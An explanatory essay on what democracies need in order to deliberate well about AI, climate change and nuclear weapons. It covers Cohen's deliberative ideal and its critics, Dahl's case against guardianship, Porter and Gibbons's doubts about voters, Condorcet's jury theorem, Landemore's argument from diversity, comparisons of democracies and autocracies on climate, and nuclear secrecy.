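# What democracies need in order to deliberate well about AI, climate change and nuclear weapons

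## Deliberation, democratic culture and existential risk explained

Deliberation is discussion in which people give each other reasons, weigh them and stay open to changing their minds before they decide. Theories of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision gets its authority from such discussion among citizens, and not from the vote count alone. AI, climate change and nuclear weapons are unusually hard cases for this idea because a bad decision about any of them could kill very many people, the facts are technical, and the public may not get a second chance. Some people conclude that experts should decide such matters, while others think an informed public can handle them with the right institutions and habits. Judging between these views requires knowing what good deliberation involves, and the usual starting point is an essay by the American philosopher Joshua Cohen.

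### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, describes an association whose members settle their common affairs by arguing in public as equals. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, calls the essay early and very influential, and later theorists mostly define their positions by what they keep of it. For Cohen, a decision is legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree on it after reasoning together. He offers this procedure as a model that real institutions should copy as far as they can, and does not claim that any parliament works this way.

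The procedure has three stages, in which members set an agenda, propose solutions with reasons, and choose one. Deliberation is free when no earlier rule or authority limits what members may consider, and when they can suppose that they will be able to act on the result. It is reasoned when everyone who makes, defends or attacks a proposal has to say why, and expects the reasons, not their own power, to decide whether it is adopted. Members are formally equal when each can add to the agenda, make and criticise proposals, and have an equal voice in the decision. Substantive equality, which is far harder to achieve, requires that the existing distribution of money and power not shape anyone's chance to contribute.

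Finally, the members look for reasons that will persuade all of them. Cohen does not guarantee that they will find any, even under ideal conditions. If they fail, they vote under some form of majority rule. He still expects the result to differ from that of a vote among people who never looked for shared reasons.

Cohen offers a psychological explanation for why this kind of deliberation would turn people toward the common good, meaning what serves all members of a community as free and equal citizens, when they could simply present private advantage in public language. Among people with different aims, "I want it" gives no one else a reason to agree. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible cannot cite that wish in defence of a tax law, so he has to find a justification that others could accept. If he keeps failing to find one, the wish itself may become more modest, such as wanting as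 much wealth as his fellow citizens would think acceptable. Cohen argues for this mechanism but does not test it, and he says it requires people to believe that others are arguing in good faith and that the result will be binding.

### The contrast with adding up preferences

On the rival view, which theorists call aggregative, democracy means combining people's existing preferences by a fair rule. Elections and bargaining between interest groups can both work this way. Cohen points out that a bargain in which every group has fair representation satisfies the ideal of fairness, so fairness alone cannot explain why political debate should be about the public good. He concludes that deliberation is a separate ideal, about the proper way to reach collective decisions.

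His deeper complaint is that people's preferences often differ from what they would want on reflection. Preferences can shift with circumstances without the person noticing, or people can deliberately adjust them to their own powerlessness. His example of deliberate adjustment is the Stoic slave, who trains himself to want slavery because he can get nothing else. The pattern also occurs in more ordinary cases. A citizen who sees no way to influence nuclear policy may tell a pollster that she has no strong view about it, and an aggregative method would count her as indifferent.

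The political scientist William Riker attacked popular self-government on different grounds. Suppose three citizens rank a carbon tax, subsidies for clean power, and no policy. The first prefers the tax, then subsidies, then no policy. The second prefers subsidies, then no policy, then the tax. The third prefers no policy, then the tax, then subsidies. Two of the three prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to no policy, and two prefer no policy to the tax. Each option therefore loses to another in a majority vote, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome. Riker inferred that institutions govern us, and that "the will of the people" is close to meaningless.

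Cohen replies that Riker treats preferences as if they existed before and apart from institutions, whereas in a deliberative democracy citizens form them through discussion. In the example, if argument persuades the second citizen that a tax is at least better than nothing, the circle disappears and the tax beats both rivals. This reply is good but limited, because argument could also create a circle where none existed. Cohen says only that it is unclear whether the instability would remain bad enough to make the ideal meaningless.

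In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas considers the proposal that an AI system could collect everyone's preferences and pick the option with the most support. He rejects it because democracy should draw on citizens' considered judgements about the common good, not their raw preferences. Even a machine that could identify those judgements would not ensure that people had formed them in informed debate, and someone would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

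### Whose manner of speaking counts, and whether conflict ever ends

Lynn Sanders (1997) opposes deliberation, though she admits at the start of her essay that doing so "seems irrational". She and the political theorist Iris Marion Young worry that if only rational argument counts, the rules favour people who already hold power, including white men, and shut out those who speak with emotion or rhetoric (summarised in Scudder 2015). Even when everyone in a forum is allowed to speak, people who sound like lawyers can get most of the attention.

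Young also distrusts the appeal to a common good. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, she writes that many deliberative theorists ask citizens to put aside local loyalties and group affiliations and look for what they have in common. She thinks this wrongly treats difference as an obstacle, since people in different social positions know different things that the public needs to hear. She would add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument, so that people who share few assumptions can begin to understand each other.

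Much of this is compatible with Cohen's view. His principle of substantive equality already implies that education and status should not decide a discussion. Stories can also provide reasons, as when a survivor's account of Hiroshima gives evidence of what a nuclear weapon does. But deliberative theorists should still insist that others may question a story and ask what follows from it, because a moving story can mislead.

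That answer does not resolve Sanders's harder point, which is that deliberation depends on a prior commitment to equality that it cannot produce by itself, and can further weaken that commitment where it is already weak. Cohen later took a position close to this. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he concedes that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that joint reasoning will prevail. He also states more explicitly than in his 1989 essay that the parties must be unable to walk away. A firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost is unlikely to submit to reasoned discussion of labour standards with its workers.

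Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objects to the aim of consensus. In her view, conflict between groups is permanent, and every apparent consensus is a temporary victory that leaves someone out. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who fight hard within shared rules, and should not hope to end their conflict through reasoning. A common reply is that deliberative theorists never promised consensus. In Cohen's account, deliberation ends with a vote, and later writers make room for fair bargaining and for agreements that people accept on different grounds. This reply leaves part of her objection unanswered, since she also doubts that anyone can say neutrally which reasons are reasonable.

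The philosopher Cristina Lafont responds that populism has an affinity with theories that hold disagreement too deep for shared reasons. She argues that if citizens owe each other no reasons, a bare majority and its leader don't have to give any either. This is a strong point against pure majority rule, though Mouffe could fairly say that the adversaries in her theory do accept limits.

The political scientist Ian Shapiro makes a blunter version of the conflict objection. He argues that politics is about interests and power, and that the powerful have no incentive to deliberate. Bächtiger and Beste think this criticism is partly misplaced, because much of it is based on Anglo-American politics and Westminster-style parliaments. They may be right, but nuclear-armed governments and large AI companies look much like the powerful actors Shapiro has in mind. For them, the deliberative ideal works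 better as a standard for judging their conduct than as a description of it.

### What culture adds to institutions

The common point of all these objections is that the procedure works only among people who already have certain habits and resources. Democratic culture means the habits, expectations and skills, beyond formal institutions, that let citizens govern themselves together. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, insist that deliberation belongs to the culture as a whole, "the agora not just the ekklesia" (the marketplace as well as the assembly). They include how large technology companies govern themselves, because those companies make rules for everyone else, such as what people may post online.

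Their model is classical Athens, which Josiah Ober, a historian at Stanford, specialises in. Each year the city chose 500 citizens by lot, from all 139 of its villages and neighbourhoods, to serve on a Council that prepared the Assembly's agenda. The Assembly met 40 times a year, and some 6,000 to 8,000 of the city's about 30,000 adult male citizens attended. A herald read out each item and invited any Athenian who wished to speak. There was time for only a few speakers, but the crowd showed its approval or shouted them down, and the presiding councillors listened for a proposal that could win wide support. The final show of hands was often close to unanimous.

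Ober and Tasioulas argue that this worked because citizens were educated for it throughout their lives. They learned to govern in the family, in local assemblies and on the Council. A man could serve at most two terms on the Council, so a large share of citizens served at some point. The city excluded women and kept slaves, and the paper treats both as grave wrongs. Its favourable view of Athenian policy is also a historian's judgement, which ancient critics of democracy would have disputed. Still, the example shows how much practice citizens had before they voted.

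In Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas sets out general preconditions for democratic deliberation. Citizens need the right to speak freely on political matters. Society must limit economic and other inequalities so that poverty or ill health doesn't keep anyone out of politics. People also need good enough education and information to deliberate. Following Ober's book *Demopolis*, he argues that a society could meet these conditions without being liberal, since it could still establish a state religion or ban offensive speech. He adds that citizens must believe their fellow citizens are capable enough to deserve a part in decisions. People who lack this belief will tend to favour guardianship, which is rule by a minority chosen for its knowledge and virtue.

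The two accounts disagree about the common good, which matters for dangers on this scale. For Ober and Tasioulas, it consists of the material, institutional and educational conditions in which every member can flourish as a free and equal citizen, and a public can be wrong about what these are. Cohen holds that public deliberation determines what is good. His view fits a dispute about how to share the costs of cutting emissions better than it fits the question of whether a machine or a missile exchange will kill everyone, because even a flawless discussion of that question can reach a false answer.

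### Three dangers compared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a vast scale from which humanity could still recover. A war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

| | Speed | Visibility | Number of actors | Reversibility |
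|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Missiles cross continents in about half an hour; arsenals change over years | The effects are known from 1945; war plans and many near misses stay secret | Nine armed states, with very few people able to order a launch | States can dismantle warheads; nobody can undo a war |
| Climate change | Decades to centuries | Scientists measure it openly; the harm builds up gradually and unevenly | Almost every state, firm and household | Warming lasts for centuries after emissions stop; extinct species do not return |
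| AI | Capabilities change within months; the speed of a disaster is in dispute | Developers know much that outsiders do not; the worst outcome has no precedent | A few companies at the frontier, many more behind them | A company can withdraw a system, but cannot recall a model that others have copied |

The public has time to deliberate about climate change but little sense of urgency. There is no time to deliberate during a nuclear crisis, so any deliberation about arsenals and the rules for using them has to happen years earlier. AI is difficult to deliberate about because the facts can change between a citizens' panel's first meeting and its last.

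Whether climate change is an existential risk depends largely on how the term is defined. Severe warming could bring famine, displacement and war, but few scientists describe a way that heat alone would kill everyone. People who call climate change existential usually point to warming far above the central forecasts, or to a chain of disasters in which hunger and migration set off wars. Others use the word for the loss of a particular nation or way of life. A low-lying island state can disappear while humanity survives, and its citizens can correctly call that existential, though in a different sense from the definition above.

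The dispute over AI is sharper. Ober and Tasioulas describe the fear of human extinction in a robot apocalypse as "rather far-fetched" and think the real existential challenge is what happens to human life and self-respect when people live alongside capable machines. Many AI researchers disagree. In 2023, several hundred researchers and executives, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

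Ober and Tasioulas argue that a machine that would exterminate humanity to make more paper clips has only what Aristotle called cleverness, skill in finding means to an end, and lacks the wisdom to judge ends. That seems right about wisdom, but it gives little comfort, because the researchers fear a system with great cleverness and no wisdom. In the same paper, they warn against assuming that one can know in advance what AI systems will never be able to do, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger far-fetched. The disagreement is about whether such systems will gain enough ability to act in the world, and whether people will keep control of them if they do, and neither signatures nor Aristotle's distinction can settle it.

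A public need not settle the label before it acts, since a risk of a hundred million deaths is reason enough to deliberate. Cohen's procedure and the classical preconditions together suggest six conditions for deliberating well. Citizens need knowledge of the danger, some of which only experts and insiders hold at first. They need the judgement to weigh a harm that may never have happened before. They need an equal voice, so that wealth does not decide whose views others hear. Their discussion needs organisation, for example in mini-publics, groups of citizens usually chosen by lot who study a question together. Their conclusions must affect decisions, or they will have little reason to argue in good faith. They also need time, which a launch warning does not allow and a fast-moving technology may not.

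## Whether the public should decide such matters at all

The case for guardianship, or rule by a qualified few, looks strongest where the facts are technical and a mistake could kill millions. The American political scientist Robert Dahl opposes guardianship but gives one of the best statements of the case for it. He presented *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, in Santiago while Chile was under military rule. In it, he tests guardianship on nuclear strategy because he thinks hardly any other policy supports the idea so well.

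### Dahl's case for guardians, and his reply

The argument for leaving such decisions to experts starts from the premise that good rulers must understand what is morally right, know which means will produce which results, and want the public good more than their own. Most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and have rarely thought through the moral questions. Scientists, officers and strategists work on the subject every day, and if they fall short, a state could train better ones. Dahl takes this argument seriously. He finds versions of it in Plato, Confucius and Lenin, and he refuses to dismiss it just because dictators have abused it, since democratic ideals would also look poor if judged the same way.

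Dahl begins his reply with the moral questions that nuclear policy depends on: whether a government may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He takes several of these from a 1983 pastoral letter by the Catholic bishops of the United States. The bishops held that even if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, striking Soviet cities in return would be wrong, because it would kill vast numbers of people who had no part in the attack. Knowing the yield of a warhead does not help anyone decide whether the bishops were right, and Dahl suspects that specialist work on these weapons may even dull a person's moral sense.

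A defender of guardianship could answer that the state should train people in both ethics and strategy. Dahl doubts that a science combining the two exists. Specialists know one field and are necessarily ignorant of others, and many of their judgements rest on untested assumptions about how the world usually works. His example is the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both things happened, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was proposing that each side return to single-warhead missiles. But many of the critics were themselves scientists and arms-control specialists, so the example is a better argument for open debate among people who disagree than for trusting laypeople's common sense over expert judgement.

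Dahl's deeper argument is about risk. Plato's guardians know what is best, but nuclear policy is a choice between gambles, and even perfect knowledge of the odds would not determine which gamble to take. One strategy might carry a 5% chance of a war that kills nearly the whole population, and another a 20% chance of a war that kills a quarter of it. Dahl describes a choice like this without giving probabilities. With these invented ones, either strategy would kill about 5% of the population on average. Someone who cares most about the nation's survival will accept the likelier but smaller war, while someone who cares most about avoiding any nuclear war will choose the other strategy, and expertise in missiles cannot settle their disagreement.

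Dahl adds a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, but they switched when the researchers worded the same options differently. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This weakens the experts' claim to superior judgement, though it also casts doubt on the public's.

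On whether guardians would be virtuous, Dahl distinguishes between delegating power and giving it away. A democracy can delegate nuclear planning to specialists and later take it back. Guardians would hold power permanently, so the people could recover it only by revolution. He thinks the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century show that power would corrupt the guardians, subordinates would distort the information they pass up, and nobody would find a satisfactory way to select guardians or remove bad ones.

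These arguments do more to refute guardianship than to support decisions by the public. If nobody has special moral knowledge, citizens don't have it either. Dahl's positive case is that people who govern themselves have a chance to learn from their mistakes and become more responsible. That is a good argument for letting the public decide about taxes or schools, but it is much weaker for nuclear war, which may leave no survivors or give them no chance to decide again.

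Voters also have little control over nuclear policy to begin with, so guardianship would take little from them. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons conflict with democracy partly because of the weapons themselves and partly because of assumptions about what nuclear strategy requires. She thinks states can avoid secrecy, excessive concentration of power in the executive, and limits on agreeing a strategy in advance, but concludes that no view of strategy makes nuclear weapons and democracy sufficiently compatible. Nuclear-armed democracies therefore already have a good deal of guardianship, although voters can still remove the guardians at elections.

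### Porter and Gibbons's doubts about voters

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue against requiring democracy without assuming that a wise elite exists. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society. These people also don't know which generation they belong to, so they have to pick principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, meaning one vote each and equal access to public office.

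Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls never discussed existential risk. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed rules that made its own extinction more likely. The choosers in Rawls's thought experiment would therefore want to know which political system is best at preventing extinction. Since there are no past human extinctions to compare, they could only judge indirectly, by whether a system tends to make informed, rational and far-sighted decisions in general. Porter and Gibbons think democracy falls short in all three respects.

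Voters stay ignorant because each has little to gain from studying the issues. A citizen who spends a hundred hours studying missile defence gives up that time for a vote that has almost no chance of changing the result. Staying ignorant is reasonable for each voter, even though it is bad for everyone. The problem is worse for AI, since understanding how a system might pursue the wrong goals takes some computer science and decision theory.

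The same calculation applies to irrationality. Voting on a false but comforting belief does a single voter almost no harm, whereas she may lose friends if she gives up a belief they share. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. Short-termism means giving too little weight to harms and benefits that come after the next election or the present generation. It is partly psychological and affects every kind of government. Elections add to it, because politicians can win votes with visible benefits now and never have to face the later generations who bear the consequences.

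Porter and Gibbons compare the choosers to a man considering a bet on a colt with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse shape, but he would need some reason to think so before he bet on the colt. They recommend "political experimentalism", which would let societies try liberal systems without equal votes. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more power, and a system that replaces elections with lotteries. Any such system would have to keep Rawls's other liberties, and any inequality of power would have to benefit the people who had less of it.

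They limit this claim in two ways. They doubt that democracy would always minimise existential risk, but they do not claim that it would fail or say which system would succeed. They also say that this doubt gives the choosers a significant reason to reject democracy as a requirement, though other reasons might outweigh it. They leave aside what they regard as Rawls's most important argument on the other side, that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

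These limits make the argument hard to refute, but they also make it rather weak. Probably no arrangement always minimises existential risk, so similar reasoning could count against requiring almost anything. Porter and Gibbons partly accept this, saying that if other liberties also got in the way of preventing catastrophe, there might be reason to drop those as requirements too. Readers who find that alarming have some reason to distrust the argument.

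Porter and Gibbons's argument also depends heavily on defining democracy as, roughly, equal and universal suffrage. That definition makes rule by a legislature chosen by lot undemocratic, though many deliberative theorists would call it democratic because every citizen has the same chance of serving. Porter and Gibbons suspect that bodies chosen by lot would counteract ignorance and irrationality better than the other reforms they consider, since members would hear experts and discuss at length. Most of their evidence is about voters who have not deliberated, so Joshua Cohen, whose ideal procedure requires citizens to reason together before deciding, could accept much of it. Porter and Gibbons add that a body which screened out very ignorant people might do better still. It might, but someone would have to write the test, which again raises Dahl's question about who selects the guardians.

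### The authoritarian argument about climate

David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith go much further in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), arguing that liberal democracies will not cut emissions in time because voters want to keep consuming, business has too much influence, and governments that impose losses lose power. They hold that survival matters more than liberty, and would have trained experts rule, much as Plato proposed. They cite Singapore as a sign that such rule can be competent. Political scientists use the term "authoritarian environmentalism" for the broader idea of a state that limits participation and imposes green policy from above.

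The argument assumes both that authoritarian governments could cut emissions quickly and that they would choose to. The first claim has some force, since a government that doesn't have to fear voters or lawsuits can close a factory or build a railway sooner. The second is much less plausible. A government that can close coal plants by decree can also open them. In recent years, China has installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity while burning more than half of the world's coal. An autocrat whose support depends on growth or oil income has as much reason to delay as an elected politician, and one who fears a coup may not plan even four years ahead.

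Enforcement is a further difficulty. In *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*, Bruce Gilley (2012) found that the Chinese approach was better at producing policies than results. Dahl's point about distorted information suggests one reason. Local officials who answer only to their superiors can report success without achieving it, and without a free press, few people can safely contradict them.

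In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that keeping citizens safe is the most basic condition of a government's legitimacy, so a severe enough climate emergency could justify authoritarian powers if nothing else worked. He also sees this as a reason to act early and avoid ever facing that choice. Anyone using his argument to defend such powers would still have to show that they would work and that the alternatives would not.

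### Condorcet's jury theorem

One reply to the charge of ignorance is that a large group can be wise even when its members are not. This argument is part of epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are justified partly because they tend to produce correct decisions. The oldest mathematical support for this view is a theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

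Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups of *k* voters. Adding this up for every *k* larger than half of *n* gives the chance that the majority is right.

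| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 56 of them will be right on average, and the actual number will usually be within five of that. A majority needs 51, so the group is wrong only when unusually few voters are right. Larger groups are wrong even less often, because chance errors cancel out. But if voters are each right only 45% of the time, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

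The theorem therefore supports democracy only if the average voter is right more than half the time. Porter and Gibbons think that voters probably fall short of this on many important questions, including existential risk, and that the correct option is often not on the ballot. Their doubt is reasonable but hard to confirm. Researchers can test whether voters know the size of the budget, but they can't test whether voters choose the best policy on advanced AI, because nobody knows what that policy is. The theorem also doesn't always favour crowds over experts. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct answer 92% of the time, which is more often than the 101 voters in the table but less often than the 1,001.

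Correlated error does more damage. If all 101 voters copy the same commentator, who is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. If they copy him on half of all questions and think for themselves on the rest, where the majority is right 84% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time overall.

Voters can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose that on three questions out of four each voter is right 60% of the time, while on the fourth the evidence is misleading and each is right only 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 55%, but a majority of 101 voters is now right about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if each voter were right 55% of the time on every question. Adding voters cannot raise that above 75%, because a larger group is even more likely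 to get the fourth question wrong. Unprecedented dangers may often mislead voters in this way, since nobody has experience of them.

Deliberation can make people's judgments more accurate by informing them, but it can also make those judgments less independent by leading everyone to follow the most persuasive speaker. Suppose discussion raises the accuracy of each of 101 people from 55% to 65%, but leads the whole group to follow one member on half of all questions. The majority would then be right about 82% of the time, slightly less often than if they had judged independently without any discussion. Condorcet's theorem alone cannot settle whether discussion helps, because that depends on how the discussion is organised.

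### Landemore's argument from diversity

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that a group whose members see a problem in different ways can do better than a group of cleverer people who all see it the same way. Experts with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point, and an outsider with a different approach may be able to help them get past it.

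She builds on a 2004 model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. They imagined a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has its own set of three step lengths between 1 and 12, and looks for a high value by checking the points that many steps ahead. In a group, each solver continues from wherever the last one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6 as a group. The best solvers used similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points.

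Landemore concludes from this that the safest course is to include everyone, or to pick people at random when there are too many to talk together, because nobody can know in advance which perspectives a future problem will need. Engineers writing a flood plan, for example, might overlook that many residents do not own cars, which a bus driver on the panel would notice. Landemore adds majority rule for the final decision.

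A simpler result about predictions is that the squared error of a group's average guess always equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread, or variance, of their guesses. If the true figure is 50 and three people guess 30, 50 and 85, their average is 55 and its squared error is 25. That is the members' average squared error, about 542, minus the variance, about 517. People sometimes claim more than this result shows. The group beats its average member but not the person who guessed 50. If a society could reliably identify her beforehand, it would do better to ask her.

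Critics have attacked the use of the Hong and Page model. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem behind it is close to trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. In the original model, the values on the ring are random, so doing best on one ring is a poor guide to performance on the next, and expertise in the ordinary sense hardly exists. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, changed the ring so that neighbouring points had similar values. Skill at one problem then carries over to similar problems, and groups of the best solvers often win.

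For AI and nuclear weapons, a more troublesome assumption in the model is that everyone recognises a better answer as soon as someone finds it. People can often recognise a better flood plan, but they cannot easily recognise a better safeguard for an AI system that does not yet exist, or a better nuclear strategy when success means that nothing happens. They may also disagree about what counts as better. Porter and Gibbons add that a diverse group still needs a minimum of competence, and they doubt that electorates have it. Landemore's argument is thus more persuasive for a panel that has time to study than for an election. It gives experts a good reason to invite outsiders, even if it does not show that outsiders should decide.

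### Experts' values and dangerous remedies

Experts may also want things that most people do not. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this criticism of the academic study of existential risk, a field in which both worked. They describe its dominant school as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three uncommon beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming posthuman, that total well-being should be as great as possible, and that, in at least some decisions, effects on the distant future should take priority over everything else.

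Such beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers shaped the field, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp note that, by this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress. Many people would call that a success. Cremer and Kemp also quote a more abstract definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", but this too leaves open whose idea of potential applies.

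The beliefs can also affect which sacrifices people consider acceptable. One of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of possible future people at 10^16, or ten thousand trillion, if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who accepted this arithmetic and recognized no moral limits could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that most people in the field do not draw that conclusion, but they worry that others could use the logic.

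Cremer and Kemp call the harm that a remedy may do "response risk". Bostrom has argued that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent it, and he imagined citizens wearing "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would find such surveillance useful. They call governments' habit of seizing emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance and detention in the United States 45 days after the attacks of September 11. Another is the nuclear bomb, which led Americans to give one person the power to launch a nuclear attack.

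They would therefore submit the field's recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to wider public approval. They argue that the future of the species belongs to everyone, that diverse groups judge better, and that voters would block extreme measures because they would bear the consequences. The claim about judgement, unlike the other two, relies on the work of Hong and Page and of Landemore, so it is open to the same objections.

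Some respond by defending the experts' values. Hardly anyone needs an unusual philosophy to oppose human extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only present citizens, already justifies spending far more on prevention. Cremer and Kemp agree that extinction is bad on many moral views, but would say that disagreement begins with the remedy, such as whether to fund research on safer AI or to stop building more capable systems.

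Effective altruists, whose movement has financed much of this research, offer another reply. They argue that donors who needed majority approval could never back a neglected cause, because a cause is neglected when most people don't yet care about it. This is a good objection to letting the public allocate research grants, but a much weaker one to letting the public decide on surveillance or a moratorium, since such policies bind everyone.

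The public also restrains dangerous policies less reliably than Cremer and Kemp suggest. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. Voters' self-interest may protect them from policies that would kill them, but it doesn't protect people born a century later. Cremer and Kemp also cite public caution about nuclear power as evidence that citizens take risk seriously, but that caution can increase harm elsewhere if it leads a country to burn coal for longer.

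A division of labour between scientists and the public is still defensible after these replies. Scientists are better placed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and what might cause it, but the people who will bear the risks should choose which ones to accept. Kemp, Xu and colleagues recommend this for climate change in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, with assessments of catastrophic scenarios feeding into open deliberation. The two roles will often overlap, because estimating a risk involves deciding which harms to count. Publishing the estimates at least allows citizens to question them.

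### Democracies and autocracies compared

Existing studies do not show that autocracies have better climate records than democracies, as we would expect if ignoring voters led to better long-term policy. However, the advantage of democracies is smaller than their defenders might hope. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004, measuring political commitments, such as ratifying climate treaties, separately from changes in emissions. Democracies made stronger commitments, but the effect on emissions was ambiguous. Raising the price of petrol annoys many more voters than signing a treaty does.

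Marina Povitkina (2018) followed 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 in *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change*. More democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions than authoritarian ones only where corruption was low. This fits the idea that votes help when officials carry out what voters decide, but not when companies can buy exemptions. Porter and Gibbons also cite Stefan Wurster (2013), who found that any democratic advantage was at best confined to local environmental problems and those with easy technical solutions, and existential risks seldom fit either description.

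These comparisons are hard to interpret because countries do not become democracies at random. Democracies tend to be richer, and richer people consume more. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. A study that holds income constant therefore leaves out one way democracy may raise emissions, while a study that does not may attribute to democracy emissions from prosperity that had other causes. Rich countries also import goods whose emissions are counted in the country that produced them. Free courts and newspapers usually accompany elections, so it is hard to tell which of them accounts for any difference in emissions.

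There are hardly any cases to compare for nuclear weapons and AI. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in very few countries. The climate results may not apply to a danger that arrives within minutes or to one that only a few developers understand.

The studies also provide no direct evidence about the systems that Porter and Gibbons would like to try. The autocracies in the data censor newspapers and jail critics, whereas a liberal epistocracy would have to protect both. The poor record of real autocracies is therefore strong evidence against trusting an authoritarian state with the climate, but only weak evidence against a liberal system that no country has tested. Porter and Gibbons are right about this, and they infer that the only definitive way to find out is to experiment.

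Dahl's distinction between delegating power and giving it away is the best reply to Porter and Gibbons. They do not say how long a trial should last or how to judge it. If citizens lose their equal votes, they also lose the ordinary way to end a trial that goes badly. Porter and Gibbons define permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so a careless trial could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. It would be safer for a democracy to give authority over one subject to a chamber chosen by lot, under a ten-year law that expires unless voters renew it.

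## How the public learns of dangers that experts and insiders know first

A chamber of citizens chosen by lot could study AI or nuclear strategy for years and still decide badly if the people who understood the danger withheld the important facts. Physicists, engineers or a company's own staff usually notice such dangers first, and what they know has to pass through governments, firms and the press before voters can use it. A government may classify it, a company may keep quiet about it, or someone with money at stake may pay to cast doubt on it. What does reach the public is often too technical for laypeople to check, so they have to decide whom to believe.

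### Nuclear secrecy

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science, recounts the history of American nuclear secrecy in *Restricted Data* (2021), named after the legal category that Congress created in 1946 for information about nuclear weapons. In *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of the book that includes Wellerstein (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), Falcone notes that the United States had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s. A handful of people then built one quickly. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that about three people probably wrote the restricted-data clause and about seven set the guidelines for the whole classification system.

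The argument for secrecy is that some details help attackers. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union, whose scientists used them to check their own work and see what to aim for. Wellerstein thinks people overrate even this kind of help. A country that wants a bomb needs factories, materials and experienced workers, and written information has seldom decided whether a state succeeded. But he takes seriously the argument that secrecy might make a bomb slower and more expensive to develop, which would give diplomats more time. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, since a government can release a secret later but can't take it back.

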